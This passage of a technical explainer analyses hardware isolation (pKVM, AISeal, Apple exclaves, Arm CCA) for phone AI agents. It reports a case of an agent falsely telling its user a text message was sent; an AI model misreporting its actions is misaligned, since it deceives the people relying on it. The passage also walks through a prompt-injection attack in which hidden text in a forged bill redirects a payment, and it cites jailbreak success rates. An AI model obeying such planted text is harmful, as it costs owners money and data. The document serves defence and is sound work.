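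The virtual machine can share memory only in whole pages, so a short message could expose whatever else is on the same page. To avoid this, it copies outgoing data into a fixed window of shared memory and keeps everything else private.

Android still schedules the virtual machine's processor time and supplies its virtual disk. If the phone runs short of memory, Android may shut the virtual machine down. An attacker who controls Android's kernel can therefore stop the agent or delete its files, but can't read them if the virtual machine encrypts them before writing them to the disk, using a sealing key that Android can't obtain.

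### What else has to work

The graphics chip and other devices can read memory without going through the processor's tables. An attacker in the kernel could tell such a device to copy page 2. pKVM therefore requires every device with direct memory access to sit behind an IOMMU, hardware that checks each device's accesses against a list of permitted pages.

An attacker who controls Android could also try to read a virtual machine's memory through TrustZone. Android can send the secure world requests to process data at a physical address, and the secure world may have no record that the address belongs to a virtual machine. pKVM therefore intercepts these requests and checks that Android is allowed to share the memory.

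This check works only if the secure world's own software follows the memory rules, so that software is part of the trusted computing base. Researchers who took over the secure world of a Xiaomi Redmi Note 11S could read and write all of the phone's physical memory. A comparable flaw on a phone with pKVM would presumably expose a protected virtual machine too.

The hypervisor also depends on verified boot. It comes in the same file as Android's kernel, which briefly runs with the hypervisor's privileges while it sets up pKVM. The kernel then gives up those privileges, and the hypervisor treats it as untrusted from then on. An attacker who altered the file without the bootloader detecting it would control the hypervisor from the start. An advantage of sharing a file is that one update replaces both programs.

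Phone makers can add modules that run with the hypervisor's privileges, for instance to operate a particular chip's IOMMU. A flaw in one of these modules could be as serious as a flaw in pKVM itself.

### What the SESIP Level 5 certificate covers

pKVM holds a certificate at Level 5 of SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms. According to Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software*, the testing laboratory Dekra evaluated the hypervisor under a scheme run by the certification body TrustCB. Level 5 includes AVA_VAN.5, the same grade of vulnerability testing that the best secure elements pass.

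The certificate is good evidence about the boundary between Android and a protected virtual machine, but it doesn't cover the programs inside the virtual machine or the phone as a whole. Each phone adds its own chip, boot software and perhaps hypervisor modules, and a mistake in any of them could undo the isolation. Certified products can also contain undiscovered flaws, as Infineon's 14-year-old flaw showed.

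Google says that Android phone makers will have to use isolation of this standard for various security operations. The requirement would matter more to most owners than the certificate, because a phone can currently run Android without protected virtual machines.

### AISeal: a vault for personal data

Google introduced AISeal, short for "on-device AI seal", on 7 October 2026. Ang and Jiang (2026) explain in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* that an assistant may build a knowledge graph, a database of connections between the owner's emails, messages, appointments and activity in apps. This database reveals more than any one app's files. AISeal places the database in a protected virtual machine, which Google calls a vault, so that it stays private even if an attacker controls all of Android.

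Only part of the system exists so far:

| Part | Purpose | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Stores and indexes personal data in encrypted form | In use with Google's AppSearch software, and phone makers can substitute their own |
| Language model | Works on the data inside the vault | Planned, through a future connection to AICore, Android's service for on-device models |
| Agents | Combine the data and the model to carry out tasks | Part of the design, but working wholly inside the vault requires the planned model |
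| Outbound controls | Let only the finished answer out to Android | Part of the design |

Ang and Jiang give the example of an assistant that summarises the owner's schedule. It would query the database and run the model inside the vault, and only the summary would reach Android. Until the model runs inside the vault, the assistant has to send the relevant appointments to a model outside it. The vault can still protect the rest of the database, but a compromised operating system could read all of the model's input.

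Help Net Security lists AISeal among the features of Android 17. A phone running Android 17 may still lack it, because AISeal also requires pKVM and hardware that restricts peripheral devices' access to memory. It is unclear which phone models use AISeal so far.

Google already had other protections for this kind of data. *Android's Agentic Future* mentions "Private Compute Core, Private AI Compute, or protected KVM" as safeguards for features such as Magic Cue, which offers the owner useful details from emails and messages without being asked. Private Compute Core is the part of Android that isolates such features from other apps and the network. Android enforces that isolation, so an attacker who controls the kernel can get past it. Private AI Compute runs larger models in Google's cloud. The "or" in Google's description leaves it unclear which of these protects a given feature on a given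 phone. Only a protected virtual machine would keep the data on the phone hidden from a compromised kernel.

### Paying the bill through AISeal

Suppose the planned parts of AISeal are working and the owner asks the agent to pay the electricity bill. The task might run like this:

| Step | Where it happens | What a compromised operating system can do |
|---|---|---|
| The bill arrives, and Android copies it into the database | Android, then the vault | Read it, or change the account number first |
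| The owner asks the agent to pay | Android | Read or change the request |
| The agent finds the bill in the database | The vault | Stop the agent |
| The model picks out the payee, account number and amount | The vault | Stop the agent |
| The outbound controls release the payment details | The vault, then Android | Read or change them |
| The agent fills in the bank's form, and the owner approves | Android | Change the form or what the owner sees |

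The attacker has several chances to redirect the payment, and AISeal removes only those in the middle. It does more for privacy, because the attacker can't copy the knowledge graph, the agent's working memory or its notes from past conversations. But if the mail app keeps its own copy of the bill in Android, the attacker can read it there. The vault mainly protects what the agent has worked out about the owner, and any stored text that no longer exists elsewhere on the phone.

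An attacker who can't open the database may still be able to query it. Android delivers the owner's requests, so the attacker could send one of his own, such as a request for a list of the owner's bank accounts, and read the answer as it comes out. The outbound controls would have to block that answer, even though the owner might legitimately make the same request. One defence would be to require fresh proof from the secure hardware that the owner had approved the request, but this would interrupt the owner more often.

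A thief who knows the PIN can use the assistant as the owner would. A malicious app that doesn't control Android can't access the vault's memory, but it can show the agent a fake bank app.

### Several services in one virtual machine

AISeal lets databases, models and agents from different suppliers share a single virtual machine. Each virtual machine needs its own operating system and part of the phone's memory, so sharing one uses less memory and battery than running several.

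The pKVM hypervisor separates the vault from Android, but only the vault's own access controls separate the services inside it from one another. If an agent in the vault reads a malicious file, a flaw in the agent's software could let an attacker run code there. An attacker who then found a flaw in the access controls or the vault's kernel could read the entire database without breaking the hypervisor. If the database had its own virtual machine, the attacker would have to break the hypervisor or find a flaw in the database's interface.

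Attackers can get into isolated software on other systems. The Hacker News' *Four-Byte Write and Timing Bug Let Researchers Run Code in Windows SmartScreen Enclave* (2026) reports that researchers with local access to a Windows 11 PC ran their own code inside an enclave, an area of memory that Windows isolates with a hypervisor. They used a flaw in SmartScreen, Microsoft's filter for dangerous websites and downloads. Microsoft fixed the flaw in September 2026. Windows and Android have different designs, but a vault that accepts data from emails and apps will face the same kind of attack.

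Ang and Jiang say the sharing is possible "without compromising isolation". That depends on how small and well tested the software inside the protected virtual machine is, and pKVM's certificate doesn't guarantee that the isolation will hold. Running an agent there is particularly risky because the agent has to process text and files from strangers.

### Apple's Secure Exclaves

Apple designed Secure Exclaves for the narrower job of listening for "Hey Siri" without giving the recording to the main operating system. A device that listens for the phrase has to process everything people say near it.

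Apple published details of the design in November 2026. In *Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data*, Pogorelec (2026) lists its uses as Siri Recap, Live Rewind and person recognition on HomeView, a home device with a camera. HomeView can recognise up to six people by face and voice. Apple says the design also strengthens the detection of "Hey Siri", in an announcement quoted in *Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing* (Tsai, 2026).

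Exclaves handle sensor data in two modes. In ambient mode, they analyse the sound or video, release only a simple result, such as a match with an enrolled person, and then discard the recording. In active mode, they can release the full sound or video to the main operating system, but an indicator must show the user that this is happening.

Exclaves have their own kernel, a modified version of the small L4 kernel that Apple also uses in the Secure Enclave. The Secure Enclave has a separate processor, while exclaves run in a special mode of the main one.

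The Secure Page Table Monitor (SPTM) controls access to memory and has more privileges than XNU, the main kernel of iPhones and Macs. Tsai's *Apple Exclaves* quotes an explanation that SPTM marks memory pages belonging to exclaves with special types and uses these types to keep XNU out. As in pKVM, a program with more privileges than the main kernel decides which memory that kernel can reach.

Apple also separates the exclaves from one another. An exclave can use a resource only if it has a capability, a handle that identifies the resource and authorises its use. For example, the exclave that recognises faces gets its face and voice models from another exclave that handles secure storage. Apple audits every interface to the main operating system to limit what information can leave the exclaves.

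Much of what outsiders know about this system comes from reverse engineering. *Modern iOS Security Features* (2025) calls official information "extremely limited", so its account of how SPTM assigns and shares memory pages comes from analyzing the compiled program. The paper also identifies Tightbeam, the framework that exclaves use to exchange messages.

### Protecting the recording indicator

A compromised operating system can switch on the microphone and hide the orange dot that warns the owner. Jamf's *How Predator spyware defeats iOS recording indicators* describes how Predator, a commercial spyware, did this on iPhones it had already taken over. Predator suppressed both the camera and microphone indicators by interfering with one function in iOS.

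The iPhone 18 Pro, iPhone 18 Pro Max and iPhone Duo use exclaves to make this harder. An exclave called the Indicator Controller releases full sensor data only after it confirms that the indicator is on and has been visible for long enough. Another exclave checks that the indicator's pixels are bright enough and aren't obscured by nearby pixels. An attacker in the main kernel can't skip these checks without also finding a flaw in the exclaves or SPTM.

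A visible indicator doesn't prove that the app has permission to record. Nik Tsytsarkin of Meta's Red Team X found that the ordinary iOS service that handles audio trusted an identity token supplied by the app (Tsytsarkin, 2026, *Who needs permissions and the orange dot that never lit*). An app could forge the token and pose as the audio service itself, which was allowed to record without asking. This let the app record even after the owner had refused permission. The orange indicator dot stayed off on an earlier version of the software but appeared on a later one. Apple fixed the flaw in August 2026.

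### What exclaves leave out

Apple presents exclaves as protection for camera and microphone data, but Siri AI works mostly from text, such as emails and messages. An attacker who takes over an iPhone's main kernel doesn't need to break into an exclave to read that text.

In the bill-paying task, an exclave might detect the words "Hey Siri", but the bank's payment form and the email containing the account number would remain in the main operating system. Apple has therefore isolated a stream of data that an agent uses occasionally, while Google is trying to isolate the personal database that an agent uses constantly. However, current iPhones already use exclaves, and an important part of Google's system is still to come.

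### Attacks on exclaves

In *Is the Secure Kernel really secure?*, Stefan Esser of the security company Antid0te examined the exclaves' kernel, which researchers call the Secure Kernel. To test what an attacker could do after gaining control of one exclave, he altered the exclave that schedules the others and ran the system on a hypervisor built for research.

An exclave requests a service from the Secure Kernel by passing it an address. The kernel reads a number there, extracts a value between 0 and 63 and uses it to choose an entry from a table of functions. The table has fewer than 64 entries, but the kernel didn't check whether the chosen entry existed. When Esser supplied a value that was too high, the kernel read past the end of the table, treated part of an error message as the address of a function, tried to run the code there and crashed.

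Esser concluded that an attacker probably couldn't use this mistake to take control, because nothing stored after the table could form a valid address. He was more concerned that the Secure Kernel always loaded at the same address and didn't use signatures to detect tampering with the table's function pointers. Apple uses address randomisation, signed pointers and memory tagging heavily in the exclaves themselves, so their kernel had weaker protection in these respects than the programs it supervises.

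That experiment began with an exclave Esser had modified himself, but he has since reported actual ways to break into exclaves. *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights* (Tsai, 2026) reprints the summary of his forthcoming talk at Black Hat Asia, a security conference. Esser's team started with a single bug in an exclave service, which gave them a foothold on older devices. An AI agent in their research system then kept finding bugs until the team could run code in exclaves on the newest devices too. The talk will cover how they moved from one exclave to the next and what it takes to tamper with the indicator lights.

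The technical details aren't public yet, so it's hard to judge how much control of the phone an attacker would need first. Apple did not appear to have replied publicly by early December 2026. If the results hold up, they weaken Apple's promise that the main operating system can't access ambient recordings, at least until Apple fixes the bugs. They also show the value of separating the exclaves from one another, since the team had to combine several bugs to move between them.

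### Arm's realms

Both pKVM and SPTM are programs that the phone's maker adds, and they run with more privilege than the main kernel. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) builds support for private virtual machines, which Arm calls realms, into the processor.

Under CCA, an ordinary hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but it can't read a realm's memory. The processor tracks which pages belong to realms and blocks Android and its hypervisor from accessing them. To give a realm more memory, the hypervisor has to go through a small piece of firmware called the Realm Management Monitor. The trusted computing base therefore includes this firmware and the secure monitor, but not the much larger hypervisor.

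A realm can use as much memory as the phone has free, whereas TrustZone's secure world usually gets a small, fixed share. A realm can also run existing software without changes. *Extending Confidential Computing for Android*, from the open-source project Islet, argues for opening this kind of protection to apps from app stores. According to the project, cryptocurrency wallets, digital identity and AI models that use personal data now need stronger isolation than TrustZone gives them.

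### AgenTEE: separate realms for the agent, model and apps

Abdollahi and colleagues used CCA to avoid putting every service in one vault. Their system, AgenTEE, gives the agent's runtime, the model and each outside app its own realm, because the companies that supply these parts may not trust one another. It starts up as follows:

1. Each company loads a public software image into a realm. The image contains no secrets.
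2. The realm opens an encrypted connection to the company and sends a signed attestation of the software it is running.
3. The company checks the attestation and then sends its private material, such as model weights or a system prompt.
4. The realms check one another's attestations and set up shared memory that neither Android nor the hypervisor can read.
5. An app in Android passes the owner's requests to the agent's realm.

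An attacker who takes over the agent's runtime can still send requests to the model but can't read its weights from memory. To read them, the attacker would have to break the model's interface or the firmware that separates the realms.

The team tested AgenTEE on OpenCCA, a prototype that runs on a development board called the Radxa Rock 5B. They built a chatbot and a trip planner, and ran each with two small models, GPT-2 Medium and Llama 3.2 1B. These are the median times for one answer:

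| Agent and model | Ordinary processes | AgenTEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.5 s | 98.3 s | 5.1% |
| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.8 s | 289.6 s | 4.2% |
| Trip planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.8 s | 170.8 s | 4.2% |
| Trip planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.3 s | 485.2 s | 4.9% |

Abdollahi and colleagues report an increase of 4.08% for the last row, but the times they list give 4.9%. Both figures are consistent with their claim that the added delay stayed below 5.15%. Realms were at most about 2.5% slower than ordinary virtual machines, so part of the delay comes from using virtual machines at all.

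The answers took between a minute and a half and eight minutes, far too long for a phone assistant. The board is slower than a modern phone, and AgenTEE couldn't use a graphics or neural processor. Arm plans an extension that would let realms use such processors securely. The percentages could then change, because answers would take much less time and passing messages between realms would account for a larger share of it.

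The team measured only the exchange between the agent and the model. A task such as paying a bill would also involve a mail app, a bank's app and several rounds of messages, and the results don't show how much those would add.

They also exclude side-channel attacks on the processor. This is a significant gap for an agent, because an attacker who controls Android can run programs on the same chip and time them precisely. In principle, he might learn something about the agent's work from the traces it leaves in shared parts of the processor, such as caches.

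### Is pKVM hardware isolation?

Ang and Jiang call AISeal's vault "hardware-isolated", but Abdollahi and colleagues write that Android's protected virtual machines lack hardware-enforced protection. Each description is incomplete.

When a compromised kernel tries to read the agent's page, the processor blocks the attempt using a table written by the hypervisor, pKVM. If an attacker exploits a flaw in pKVM to add the page back to Android's table, the processor will let Android read it.

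CCA doesn't remove the need to trust software either, since firmware sets which pages the processor treats as belonging to realms. Its advantage is that this firmware is small and the hypervisor has no power over the realms' memory. The size of that advantage over pKVM is uncertain. The Android Open Source Project describes the part of KVM that runs with more privilege than the kernel as small, so the 300,000 lines that Abdollahi and colleagues attribute to a hypervisor may overstate how much code must be trusted in pKVM.

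| | pKVM | Secure Exclaves | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it isolates | Virtual machines | Camera and microphone processing | Virtual machines |
| Who blocks the access | Processor | Processor | Processor |
| Software that sets the rules | Hypervisor | SPTM | Realm Management Monitor and secure monitor |
| In phones | Yes | Yes | No chips on sale in April 2026 |

For a phone's owner, "hardware isolation" is therefore a less useful label than a list of the software that could break it.

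### What crosses the boundary

A completely isolated agent would be useless, because it has to receive requests, show results and act in other apps. On today's phones, the main operating system handles most of these interactions.

Requests pass through Android's kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can change "pay the electricity bill" to "pay this invoice" before the agent sees it. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that owners trust the operating system that takes their input and delivers it to the agent. If that assumption fails, their design still protects the companies' secrets but no longer guarantees that the agent is working on the owner's request.

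The screen is just as exposed, because Android can replace the agent's message with a false one. Apple's indicator dot shows that isolated software can check part of what a screen displays, but a dot is much simpler to check than a payee and an amount. Android's Protected Confirmation is meant to handle such details, and a bank could require it for payments the agent prepares.

An agent's actions are easier to protect if the developer of the app it uses supports the protection. In AgenTEE's design, a bank could put its payment software in a realm. The agent would pass the account number through protected memory, and the bank's realm would send the order over an encrypted connection. Android would carry the data but couldn't read or change it. A mail service could deliver the bill to a realm in the same way. But an agent that taps through the bank's ordinary app gets none of this protection,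 since Android runs the app, draws the form and delivers the taps.

A payment can go to the wrong account even if it travels entirely between realms, because isolation does not detect a bill that was forged before it reached the phone. The bank then receives the forged account number unchanged.

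## When the agent is deceived and the hardware works as designed

An attacker can redirect a payment by emailing the phone's owner a prompt injection, without touching the phone or its software. Suppose he copies a genuine €80 electricity bill, including the supplier's real account number, which ends in 2210. He then adds a line in white text on a white background, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and now takes payments at an account ending in 7731.

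The owner sees an ordinary bill, but an agent that fetches the message through the mail app's search function may also receive a hidden line of text. An attacker targeting an agent that works from screenshots would need visible text, perhaps in small print at the bottom of the bill.

### A payment that passes every check

Suppose the phone runs the agent and its model in a protected virtual machine, which is more protection than current products offer, and the bank requires a fingerprint for every payment. The owner asks the agent to pay the bill, and the hidden line misleads the model:

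| Stage | What the phone or the bank checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The phone starts | Signatures on the boot software and operating system | Valid |
| The agent starts | Hash and signer of its code | Genuine |
| The agent reads the bill | Whether other software may access its memory | Access blocked |
| The agent enters the account ending in 7731 | Nothing | No check |
| The owner approves the payment | Fingerprint | Matches |
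| The payment key signs the order | Proof of the owner's approval | Valid |
| The bank receives the order | Signature and attestation | Valid |

The bank sends €80 to the attacker. The model got the wrong account number from the text of the bill, and no hardware checks that step. Isolation may even help the attacker slightly, because security software in Android can't scan the virtual machine's memory for suspicious text.

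### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this kind of failure a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write usage statistics in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for some of the compiler's output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

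The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own special permission, and no way to state which one it was using. An agent is in a similar position. Its permissions come from the owner, but its instructions can come from anyone whose text it reads. The argument about hardware runs as follows:

1. The phone's hardware checks which code makes a request.
2. A deceived agent is genuine code with real permissions.
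3. Those checks therefore give the same result for the agent's harmful requests as for its proper ones.

Besides checking code, hardware can require a fingerprint before it uses a key. The fingerprint proves that the owner was present, but not that he noticed the last four digits of an account number.

A phone could also record where the account number came from. To examine how useful such records would be, Ahn and Lee (2026), in *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, took the correct solutions to a set of test tasks for agents and picked out sensitive values such as recipients, amounts and addresses. Of 81 such values, 44 appeared only in the emails, files and other material the agent had to consult, not in the user's request. With a narrower definition of "sensitive", the count was 25 of 57. A rule against using outside information would therefore block a lot of ordinary work, including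 paying a genuine bill when the supplier's account number also arrives by email.

The agent's permissions could change during a task. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C passes on the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. An agent that had just read a stranger's email would lose access to the bank's app. This would defeat the attack, but it would also stop the agent from paying bills that arrive by email.

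The conclusion holds for checks on the identity and integrity of the code, but it doesn't rule out checks on the request itself. A bank that knows the supplier's usual account can refuse to pay a different one, regardless of why the agent chose it.

Hardy's remedy was to replace general permissions with capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and authorises its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for his output file, but he couldn't give it one for the billing file because he had none. For an agent, the equivalent would be permission to pay one particular account.

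David C doubts that anyone can stop a language model from confusing data with instructions. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. He calls it an "inherently confusable" deputy and recommends fixed safeguards that limit what it can do.

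### Altered agents and ordinary mistakes

The hardware is much more likely to help against an attacker who changes the agent itself. Attestation can reveal changes made to the runtime's code before it starts, and a protected virtual machine can keep the attacker out while it runs. Altered weights are harder to detect if the agent downloads them as data, but a developer could have the attested code check their hash before loading them.

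False information in the agent's memory is a less clear case. Sealing protects a record of the wrong account just as it protects a correct one, so an attacker who plants such a record can change the agent's later behaviour without altering any code or weights.

A model can also go wrong without an attacker, as Zou and colleagues found when they tested Doubao. On a phone without a SIM card, the agent tried to send a text message and told its user it had sent it, although the screen showed that sending had failed. In another test, the user asked Doubao to forward a memo that contained a passcode and an instruction not to include the passcode in the message, but Doubao included it.

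Attestation would look normal whether the agent was deceived or made a mistake without being deceived. A payment limit or a careful owner can catch either problem, because these checks don't depend on its cause. A filter that looks for malicious instructions would find nothing if the agent had simply made a mistake.

### How often the attacks work

Attack success rates in recent tests range from zero to more than 85%, depending largely on how well the attacker tailors the text to the task.

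*MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 83 attacks across 12 apps on an Android emulator. Some put text in emails, messages or posts, and the rest used fake dialog boxes in a doctored app. Its system first ran the agent to see which screens it visited, then chose one where the agent was about to make an important decision. The system wrote several versions of the text, graded the agent's response to each and rewrote the best ones, with up to 15 tries per task.

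*MobileWorldSafety* gave each of its 142 tasks its own malicious text, without this cycle of practice and revision. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, put text into ordinary user content, such as comments and reviews, on 1,111 screenshots and tested only the agent's next action. Ahn and Lee used a small number of prepared injections that tried to redirect a message:

| Model | Attack | Success |
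|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Templates from earlier tests | 6.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Text refined over up to 15 tries | 85.1% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Templates from earlier tests | 34.5% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Text refined over up to 15 tries | 85.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Text written for each task | 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Text written for each task | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Text in ordinary user content, one action | 30.2% |
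| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Prepared injections | 0 of 59 |
| GPT-5 | Prepared injections | 0 of 49 |

The two results for Gemini-3.1-Pro are the most informative because only the wording of the attack differed. For malicious text without the fake dialog boxes, the attack's success rate rose from 10.6% to 81.8%. A model that resists every prepared attack may therefore still fall for one tuned against it. Ahn and Lee caution that a rate of zero doesn't prove robustness.

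The system found working text within its 15 tries for 85.1% of tasks. An attacker can't practise on the victim's phone, but he could presumably buy the same model of phone and practise on that.

GUI-Owl is small enough to run on a phone, and the templates deceived it about five times as often as they deceived Gemini. Jin and colleagues suggest that lightweight models are worse at recognising unsafe instructions. If so, developers who run a small model on the phone keep the owner's messages out of the cloud but make the agent easier to deceive with crude attacks.

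Fixed tests can also make an agent look safer than it is. When a security expert chose where to put the text, GUI-Owl never reached it in 22.9% of tasks, and a simple count would treat those tasks as successful defences. *MobileWorldSafety* excludes such runs from its rates. It also counts attacks the agent only partly carried out, which raises its figures. The models it tested date from late 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

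Warning the model helps somewhat. In *MobileWorldSafety*'s tests, telling Qwen3.5-397B to treat outside content as untrusted reduced the attack success rate from 51.6% to 37.0%. However, the number of tasks in which the agent resisted the attack but failed to finish the job rose from 2 to 20.

Filtering out text that looks odd is unlikely to help much, because Guo and colleagues found no correlation between how realistic an injected screenshot looked and whether it deceived the agent.

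Malicious text can also reach the agent through a notification the owner hasn't asked about. *Not an A11y* (2026) tested the agent framework MobileRun with the model Gemma4:31B and found that injected notifications succeeded 80% of the time. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*, reported that malicious notifications also worked against Google's Gemini.

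### Two studies of AI phones

ByteDance protects Doubao with some of the hardware described in earlier sections. According to Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025), a translation of ByteDance's security white paper, the phone decrypts models using services in a TEE, and the system refuses to load them if it detects an attempt to gain high privileges. In the white paper, ByteDance also promises a second confirmation for six kinds of high-risk operation, including financial ones.

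Zou and colleagues tested the finished product from outside, without access to its internal workings. They followed the agent through four stages of its work and found weaknesses in each:

- **Identity.** Doubao doesn't verify the signature of an app before using it, which is why the counterfeit WeChat and Gmail apps worked. Apps can't verify Doubao either, so their defences may mistake it for malware.
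- **Perception.** The agent treats what appears on the screen as true, including fake buttons and phishing links.
- **Cognition.** The owner's instructions and text from strangers enter the model together, and the agent's long-term memory lacks integrity checks.
- **Execution.** The agent has very broad permissions and no filter on what it sends. Asked to forward a recent message, it passed on a verification code.

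The team also ran 80 tasks from an existing safety benchmark on two versions of Doubao. On the 45 high-risk tasks, the standard version did something harmful 42.2% of the time and the more powerful version 40.0%. Ten of the tasks contained prompt injections, and neither version followed any of them. The failures came from other tasks, such as those on private information and ethics.

Ten tasks are too few to show that Doubao is safe from injections. An agent that obeyed one injection in four would have about a 6% chance of resisting ten in a row. Zou and colleagues suspect ByteDance had patched the agent against known patterns.

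Aura is a proposed operating system that would replace this kind of agent. A system agent plans the task but can't operate apps. Each app supplies its own agent, which has narrow permissions, and the Agent Kernel controls everything that passes between agents. Verified boot checks the Agent Kernel, and a TEE protects it and holds the keys that prove each agent's identity. The Agent Kernel labels all outside data as tainted. If a tainted value, such as the account number from the bill, is about to be used in a payment, the phone stops and asks the owner.

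In tests, Aura completed 94.3% of 35 routine tasks, compared with 74.3% and 77.1% for the two versions of Doubao. It did something harmful in only 2 of the 45 high-risk tasks. But Aura used Gemini-3-Flash and ran on a simulated phone with mock apps, while Doubao had to work through real screens, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the Agent Kernel. A real version would also need app developers to cooperate.

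At the CanSecWest security conference in 2026, Li Shi of the security company DARKNAVY presented *When AI starts to take actions*, a talk about an attack on a phone built around an agent. Shi reports steering the agent into actions an attacker had chosen, despite safeguards around sensitive operations. The attack reached private data such as messages and media. The developers kept adding defences in the cloud, but one of Shi's techniques still worked in February 2026. The summary of the talk describes a clear trade-off between security and usability but gives no success rates.

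### Approving each payment

Asking the owner to approve every payment takes the final decision away from the model. The secure element can require a fingerprint for each signature, so the agent can't give the approval itself. But how well this works depends on how carefully the owner checks each payment. Ahn and Lee tested a gate that held back every message until the user confirmed it. When nothing was confirmed, the gate stopped all ten attacks and all ten legitimate messages, leaving the user to tell them apart.

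The owner also needs something to compare the request with, and few people know their electricity supplier's account number. Someone who approves many routine actions a day will probably stop reading the requests closely.

On phones that support it, Android Protected Confirmation guards against a compromised operating system. Secure hardware controls the screen while the owner reads and confirms a short message, so the operating system can't show one account while the key signs for another. But with the forged bill, the protected screen would correctly show a payment of €80 to the account ending in 7731. The screen would be more useful if the bank added a warning that the owner had always paid this supplier at a different account.

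The approval also has to apply to one specific payment. The phone can do this by signing the details together:

```
approval = Sign(payment key, H(payee + amount + challenge))
```

H is again a hash function, and the challenge is the bank's single-use random number. If malware changes the account after the owner approves, the hash no longer matches and the bank rejects the order. Ahn and Lee's design similarly ties each approval to the calling app, the action and the value, and the approval expires after one use or a set time. Their tests supplied approvals automatically, so the results don't show how people would respond.

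This binding doesn't help if the hidden line changes the account before the owner approves. The approval then covers the attacker's account, and the signature is valid.

A standing authorisation is closer to Hardy's capabilities. The owner could authorise the agent to pay up to €150 a month to the account ending in 2210, and the bank would refuse any other payee:

| Safeguard | Malware changes the account after approval | Hidden text changes it before approval |
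|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint only | Payment can go through | Payment goes through if the owner approves |
| Fingerprint, protected display and approval tied to the payment | Bank refuses | Payment goes through if the owner approves |
| Standing authorisation for the account ending in 2210 | Bank refuses | Bank refuses |

A standing authorisation also lets the agent pay while the owner is asleep. Secure hardware can require a fingerprint when the owner sets up the authorisation and can protect the key that signs later payment orders, but the bank has to enforce the limit on those payments.

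The agent could still pay the right supplier too much, up to the €150. The owner could also create the authorisation from a forged bill. If the supplier really changes banks, the owner has to confirm the new account separately, for example on the supplier's website or by phone.

### Limiting apps and destinations

Permissions for individual apps limit how much damage a deceived agent can do. An agent without access to the photo library can't be tricked into sharing photos from it. But an owner who wants the agent to pay bills has to give it access to the mail and bank apps, which is all the access an attacker needs to get a forged bill paid.

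Hardware adds little here. Android enforces the permissions, so an attacker who controls its kernel can get round them.

Outbound filters control where an agent can send data, so they can stop it from uploading the owner's messages to an attacker's server. In Aura, each app's agent comes with a signed list of internet domains, and the Agent Kernel blocks traffic to any others. AISeal's planned outbound controls would limit what leaves its protected virtual machine, and the hypervisor would protect the filter from Android.

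It won't stop the forged payment, which goes to the bank's own server like any other, or harm done through permitted messages. Doubao, for example, forwarded a verification code to one of the user's contacts, and sending messages to contacts is normal for a messaging app.

Ahn and Lee modified Android to record which apps had supplied text to the agent in the past 60 seconds. If any of those apps was untrusted, the system blocked the agent from sending anything without confirmation. In one test, the model Qwen2.5-7B chose the attacker's recipient all ten times, and the system blocked all ten messages.

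The filter also blocked all ten legitimate messages that followed after the agent read untrusted text. Because the record lasted 60 seconds, it could interfere with the owner's next task. The filter misses malicious text in an app on the trusted list, so if the mail app is on that list, the filter does not stop the forged bill.

### Fixed rules outside the model

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, keeps text from strangers away from the model that makes the plan. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, explains how the system works, and applied to the electricity bill it would go roughly like this:

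1. A planning model sees only the owner's request. It writes a short program: find the latest electricity bill, extract the account number and amount, and pay.
2. An interpreter, an ordinary program with fixed rules, runs the plan and fetches the email.
3. A second model reads the email and returns the account number and amount. It can't use any tools.
4. The interpreter labels both values with where they came from and who may read them.
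5. Before the payment, a policy checks the values and their labels and allows or denies it.

The hidden line can't add a step to the plan, such as forwarding the inbox to the attacker, because the planning model never sees the email. But it can make the second model return 7731 instead of 2210. Only the policy can stop that, for example by limiting payments to accounts the owner has saved. A policy that rejects every account number taken from an email would also reject genuine bills from new suppliers, so in those cases the system would have to ask the owner.

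The separation reduces performance somewhat, because the planning model has to decide what to do before any model has read the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

Agents that work through the screen are harder to protect this way, since they usually choose each tap after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the approach by having the planning model write out the possible branches in advance. On OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, larger commercial models kept up to 57% of their normal performance.

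That version is still vulnerable to branch steering, in which an attacker chooses which part of the approved plan the agent runs. For example, a plan might have one branch for a bill that is due and another for a bill whose details have changed. An attacker can draw a fake button or notice that sends the agent down the more dangerous branch while it stays within the plan.

CaMeL probably suits Android's AppFunctions better than screen automation, because an app function has named parameters, such as payee and amount, that a policy can check directly.

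Hardware could make such rules much harder to bypass. If the interpreter and its policies ran in a protected virtual machine, a compromised Android kernel couldn't rewrite them. Attestation could also show the bank which version of the policies had approved the payment. The bank would learn more from this than from a certificate for the agent's code alone, but the protection would still depend on what the policies allow, and a rule permitting any payment under €100 would let the forged bill through.

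### Google's controls for Gemini Intelligence

Google lists several controls for Gemini Intelligence, its set of AI features for Android. Most have little effect on the forged bill:

| Control | Effect on the forged bill |
|---|---|
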